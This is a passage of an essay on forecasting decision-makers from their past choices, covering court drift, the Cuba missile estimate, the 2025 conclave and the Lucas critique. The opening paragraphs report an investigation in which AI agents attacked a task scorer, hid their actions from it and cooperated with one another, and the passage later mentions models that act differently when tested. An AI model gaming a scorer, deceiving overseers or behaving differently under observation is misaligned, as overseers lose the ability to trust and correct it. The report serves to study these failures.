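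One reason to take that reasoning seriously is that the agents went to some trouble to mislead the scorer about their actions but showed little interest in disguising their thoughts, although METR isn't sure why. They often wrote that the attack was outside the task, and METR found no case of an agent deciding that it was an intended part of the task. This counts against the idea that they misunderstood the rules. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but most of those that expressed ethical doubts carried on.

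It is harder to judge whether the agents cared about one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information, and some agents described this as generosity. Many of the volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they had little to lose by helping. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another gave up a similar experiment after deciding that it put its own task at too much risk. As in Andreoni and Miller's experiments, an observer needs to know how much someone gives up by helping before judging how generous they are.

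Another possible explanation is that agents treated the requests and assignments they received from one another on the message board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings. If that training carried over, an agent might have joined because others asked it to, and then written a justification that mentioned the scorer. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigators couldn't test this.

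The record had other weaknesses. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised, though METR found only small, obvious trials of disguise. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives look better than they were. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. METR noticed no deliberate deception in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule it out.

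Even if METR is right, the agents wanted to understand the scorer only as a means to something else. They may have valued a high score for its own sake, or they may have wanted to complete their assigned task and had only the score to show whether they had succeeded. Either aim would lead an agent with an impossible task to study the scorer. The two aims would lead to different behaviour on a task that an agent could either complete properly for no credit or cheat on for a full score.

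METR has called for investigations that go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions METR wants answered, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Such work could take weeks or months. It would also require experiments that METR couldn't run on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigators could study only the model's past actions, without giving it a new task to distinguish between the explanations.

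## When past decisions stop predicting future ones

A court or a government keeps making decisions, so an observer can check old inferences against new choices. Sometimes the new choices don't fit, even though the observer read the record correctly. The decision-maker may have changed, or may face a situation with no real precedent. People who learn that others are predicting them may also start to behave differently. Some bodies decide so rarely and secretly that their record never supported a confident forecast.

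### Justices who move

Of the 26 US Supreme Court justices who had served ten or more terms since 1937, 22 showed clear ideological movement, although commentators have usually assumed that justices arrive with settled views and keep them. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) measured this movement using Martin–Quinn scores, which allow a justice's position to shift a little each term. Twelve justices moved left, seven moved right and three moved in both directions. Only Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Clarence Thomas showed no clear movement.

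Some justices moved much further than others. David Souter was probably the Court's middle justice in his first two terms, but by the mid-2000s he was closer to its most liberal member than to its centre. Felix Frankfurter began slightly left of centre in 1938 and finished as the second most conservative justice. William Rehnquist scored 4.22 in 1975, further right than Thomas's 3.45 in 2004. He drifted left after becoming Chief Justice in 1986 and was still a conservative at the end, but closer to the centrist Anthony Kennedy than to Thomas. Earl Warren changed only in his first two terms. The count of 22 out of 26 therefore includes some shifts that would hardly affect a forecast.

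In 1972 Harry Blackmun dissented when the Court struck down existing death penalty laws, but in 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". This reversal is better evidence that he changed than a falling score, though he maintained that the Court had moved and he had not. If all nine justices moved left together, the shift would appear in the scores as a change in the cases. The scores can show that Blackmun moved relative to his colleagues, but not how far the whole Court moved, which adds to Farnsworth's doubts about comparing distant years.

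A gradual change in a justice's preferences can still decide a case. Epstein and colleagues think that if Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her early preferences, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote for the law school's admissions policy in *Grutter*. They also found that justices usually vote as the appointing president expected in their first term, but that the connection weakens within a decade, so a reputation formed at the confirmation hearings is a poor guide to how a justice will vote in their fifteenth year.

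### How much weight old decisions deserve

Suppose a judge ruled for employers in 30 of 40 earlier cases, but in only three of the next ten. If the judge still ruled for employers 75% of the time, the chance of three or fewer such rulings in ten cases would be about one in 285.

That figure overstates the evidence because it treats the old rate as exactly 75%, when a judge with a somewhat lower true rate could easily have ruled for employers in 75% of 40 cases. A test that allows for this gives a probability of about 1.2% that a random ten of the 50 cases would contain three or fewer of the 33 rulings for employers. The observer also needs to account for how many judges they were watching. Among 30 judges who haven't changed and whose rate really is 75%, there is a 10% chance that at least one will rule for employers three or fewer times in ten cases.

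Despite the 0.4% figure, the judge may not have changed. Suppose the observer initially thought a change 5% likely and considered all new rates equally likely if the judge did change. The probability of exactly three rulings in ten is then 9.1% if the judge changed and 0.31% if not. This evidence multiplies the odds of a change by about 29, raising its probability from 5% to 61%.

The forecast for the next case depends on how much the old cases count:

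| Weight of each old case | Calculation | Chance of a ruling for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a new case | 33 / 50 | 66% |
| Half | (15 + 3) / (20 + 10) | 60% |
| One tenth | (3 + 3) / (4 + 10) | 43% |

Giving the old cases full weight makes sense if the observer has no reason to expect a change and the recent cases look unusual, for example if seven of the ten involved a statute that plainly favoured the worker. Half weight suits a judge who drifts slowly, since old cases then become less relevant each year but still matter. (A smoother version reduces each case's weight according to its age.) Cutting the weight to a tenth is reasonable after an identifiable break, such as a new statute or a promotion to a court that no higher court reviews. The drawback is that the forecast then rests mostly on ten cases, a small enough sample to mislead badly.

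We can use the earlier calculation to choose a weight. If the judge hasn't changed, the forecast is 75%. If the judge has changed to an unknown new rate, the forecast is about 33%, based on three rulings in ten. With a 61% probability of change, the weighted average is 50%, between the forecasts from half weight and one-tenth weight. Someone who initially thought a change was 20% likely, perhaps because the judge had just been promoted, would forecast 38%. The right weight therefore depends on how often judges in this position change, which an observer can estimate from other judges' careers.

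Comparing a judge with colleagues can help show whether the judge has changed. If they all began ruling for workers at the same time, it is more likely that the law or the mix of cases changed. The clearest sign of drift is a run of surprising rulings from one judge while colleagues hearing similar cases rule as before.

### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union was sending large amounts of military equipment to Cuba, and US intelligence agencies had to judge what it would do next. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate the agencies approved on 19 September, concluded that the main purpose of the buildup was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The agencies acknowledged that nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but they judged that placing them there would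 be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require Soviet leaders to accept far more risk than they had so far. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

Sherman Kent, who headed the office that wrote the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He explained that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles, so they turned to precedent. They considered how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in earlier crises and how angry Americans were about Castro, and asked whether those leaders would take such a risk in Cuba of all places. Kent wrote that the pattern of Soviet policy "shouted out its negative".

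The evidence strongly supports Kent's defence. The CIA's inspector general later found only eight reports, out of more than a thousand, that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong, so an analyst who took every alarming report seriously would have raised many false alarms.

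Kent's account is weaker on the reasoning. He says the analysts failed because they could not believe that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would make such a mistake. But they were forecasting what Khrushchev would do, whether or not it was wise. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms for machines, the analysts assumed that Khrushchev was a competent planner with the same information they had.

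The analysts also seem to have been roughly right about what Khrushchev wanted. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique in the CIA's own journal, Smith (2007) uses later historical research to argue that Khrushchev feared losing Cuba to an American invasion, and that the missiles' wider strategic value was probably secondary. The analysts had named the same fear in their estimate, but they misjudged his beliefs. Khrushchev calculated that the United States would not dare to attack once the missiles were working. Kent admits that the analysts never pursued the argument that Moscow might see long-range missiles as a stronger deterrent.

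The precedents were also weaker evidence than they sounded. The Soviet Union had never before had an ally so close to the United States, so its "practice to date" included no case where it could have put missiles there and chose not to. Never having done something is good evidence of unwillingness only if there were chances to do it. The record may also have been incomplete. *Operation Fürstenberg*, a translated German magazine article, reports that the Soviet Union secretly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959. This was less daring because Soviet troops already occupied the country, but it weakens the claim that sending such missiles abroad was out of character.

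Smith recommends that analysts list their assumptions, compare rival explanations and report unlikely outcomes that would matter a great deal. Applied to Cuba, this might have meant splitting the forecast in two. Say there was a 20% chance that Soviet leaders thought they could get away with it, a 50% chance that they would send missiles if they thought so, and a 2% chance if they did not. The overall probability is

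0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02 ≈ 12%

The numbers are invented. A 12% chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba could still fairly be called "unlikely", but it is easily high enough to justify more reconnaissance flights. Nearly all the risk in the calculation comes from one assumption, that Moscow understood how Washington would react. Smith suggests that examining this assumption might have led the US government to tell the Soviets explicitly how it felt about Castro.

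Kent anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that a list of everything an adversary might do is useless to people who have to plan, and that those who keep describing the worst case will eventually be ignored. Probabilities answer much of that objection, because they let an analyst mention a danger without treating every danger as equally likely. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on an estimate from January 1962, analysts had already named Soviet missile bases in Cuba as a possibility, though an unlikely one "for some time to come".

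John McCone, the director of the CIA, did expect the missiles. He told a group of presidential advisers on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk, and he held to this view although his own experts disagreed. He was right, but a single correct dissent doesn't show that his reasoning was better in general. It would help to know how often he had predicted dramatic moves that never happened.

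### A conclave with almost no record

When Pope Francis died in April 2025, forecasters trying to predict his successor had far fewer past decisions to study than analysts of Soviet policy, who had decades of them. Cardinals choose a pope in a closed meeting called a conclave, under an oath of secrecy, and burn their ballots. They had held only ten conclaves since 1900. Francis had appointed about four in five of the 133 electors, so most of them had never voted in one.

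Before the papal vote, bettors on the website Polymarket put the chance of Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, being elected at a little over 25%, and that of Luis Antonio Tagle of the Philippines at about 20%. Robert Prevost, an American who had spent much of his career in Peru, was at about 1%. The cardinals elected Prevost on 8 May, the second day of voting, and he became Pope Leo XIV.

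Picking one of the 133 electors at random would have given Prevost a 0.75% chance, so bettors rated him barely above an average cardinal. Their prices may still have been well calibrated. If 25 outsiders each have a 1% chance, one of them will win a quarter of the time, and the prices will look badly wrong whenever that happens. Judging their calibration would require many conclaves, which would take centuries at the recent rate.

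Still, forecasters had reason to distrust a short list of favourites. A winner needs two-thirds of the votes, 89 in this case, so a cardinal whom many electors would accept as a second choice can beat one with more devoted supporters. Outsiders hear about the prominent candidates but seldom learn whom the electors would accept as a second choice.

The base rate was little help either. No pope had ever come from the United States, and commentators often said that the cardinals would avoid choosing one from a superpower. Like the Soviet Union's practice before Cuba, this record contained few real opportunities for a different choice. The United States did not exist for most of the papacy's history and had no cardinals until 1875.

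When white smoke announced an early result, Parolin's price rose sharply. Bettors apparently inferred from the quick decision that the favourite had won. But the smoke showed only that at least 89 cardinals had agreed on someone. A quick decision made Parolin's election more likely only if the cardinals were less likely to agree quickly on anyone else, and nobody outside the conclave had good evidence of that.

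Before the conclave, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan mapped connections among the cardinals, such as shared membership of Vatican bodies. Prevost ranked first on one measure of standing in the network. Their other rankings put other cardinals first, so the work offered a useful shortlist, not a forecast of his election. Still, it suggests that when votes are secret, evidence about who knows and trusts whom may be more useful than guesses about ideology.

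In such cases, forecasters can see the warning signs in advance. If they can't say which past decisions their probabilities are based on, and nothing they learn during the process would show that those probabilities are wrong, they should spread their probabilities widely.

### When people act on the forecast

Judges, officials and the people who deal with them can read forecasts and respond to them, unlike cardinals in a conclave, who have no contact with the outside world and can't follow the betting. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why such responses can destroy a reliable pattern, in an argument about economic policy known as the Lucas critique. Unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, partly because inflation took people by surprise. Firms that saw their own prices rise hired more workers before noticing that their costs were rising too. If a government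 relies on this pattern and lets prices rise to create jobs, people come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

The same thing can happen to a court's record even if no judge changes how they decide cases. Suppose workers bring 100 claims, of which 80 are weak, with a 10% chance of success, and 20 are strong, with a 60% chance. They win 20 of the 100. Then a forecasting tool becomes popular, and 70 of the weak claims settle. Of the 30 claims left, workers win one weak claim and 12 strong ones, which raises their success rate to 43%. A tool that still relied on the old 20% would be far too low, and an observer might think the judges had become more sympathetic to workers.

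Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints, which should change less than their patterns of behaviour when policy changes. This is the best practical reason to infer values, even for someone who only wants forecasts.

Judges may react to forecasts too. *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports Justice Sotomayor's April 2026 remarks on AI systems that predict the Court's rulings. She worried that the justices might not be open enough to new ideas. A month earlier, according to Stiglitz, Chief Justice Roberts had worried that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". Forecasts would become less accurate if judges shared Sotomayor's concern and tried to be less predictable. They would become more accurate if judges deferred to them as Roberts feared, but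 only because the forecasts would be influencing the rulings.

Predictability alone doesn't show that a judge has a closed mind. A judge who always applied clear statutes as written would be very easy to predict, and most people would approve.

To test whether forecasts influence a decision-maker, an observer could publish them for a random half of pending cases and keep the rest sealed. If the published and sealed forecasts differed in accuracy by more than chance would explain, publication was probably influencing the decisions. Developers have a similar problem with language models that detect a test and behave differently in it.

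### Should courts limit prediction?

France has gone furthest in restricting predictions of how judges will act. A March 2019 law forbids reusing the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. People may still study published decisions if they don't profile the individuals who made them. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that such profiles could lead to pressure on judges or help litigants choose favourable courts.

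Profiles can also be unfair because judges hear different mixes of cases. Another reason is that French courts often decide in panels and don't publish dissents, so an analyst may attribute a ruling to a presiding judge who voted against it.

But the ban also prevents people from finding real differences between judges that the public ought to know about. In 2016 the French lawyer Michaël Benesty published an analysis suggesting that some judges rejected nearly all appeals against deportation orders while others rejected far fewer. Such figures need careful checking, but a migrant whose future depends on which judge hears the appeal has a serious complaint. The ban also favours lawyers and companies that appear in court often, because they can remember how a judge tends to rule without compiling data.

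Stiglitz proposes gentler controls for American courts. He wants courts to leave prediction possible, because forecasts help people obey the law and settle disputes cheaply, but he thinks too much reliance on them could stop the law from developing. Thurgood Marshall, who argued *Brown v. Board of Education* for the families challenging school segregation, doubted beforehand that a majority of the justices would overturn the precedent allowing it. A model trained on earlier decisions would probably have predicted that he would lose. If people settle because of such forecasts, courts get fewer chances to reconsider old rulings and publish fewer opinions explaining the law. The models would eventually become less accurate too, since they are trained on those opinions.

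He suggests three things that courts could adjust:

- **When they name the judges.** The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. announces its panels about two months before argument, partly because it hoped that more parties would settle. Three other federal appeals courts wait until the morning of the argument.
- **Whether opinions carry an author's name.** Unsigned opinions tell a model less about each judge.
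- **Whether judges may publish dissents.** The Court of Justice of the European Union doesn't allow it, and Germany's constitutional court didn't publish dissents until 1971.

Changing when courts name the judges on a case seems the easiest option to defend, because it is simple to reverse and the public still learns who decided each case. But it wouldn't hinder forecasters at the Supreme Court, where the same nine justices hear nearly every case. Removing judges' names and dissents would hinder forecasters much more, but Stiglitz accepts that it could also change how judges decide. A judge who can't dissent in public may bargain harder in private, or give up sooner. The public would also lose its best evidence of how each judge uses their power, and people would still try to predict rulings from rumour and reputation, as they do for a papal conclave.
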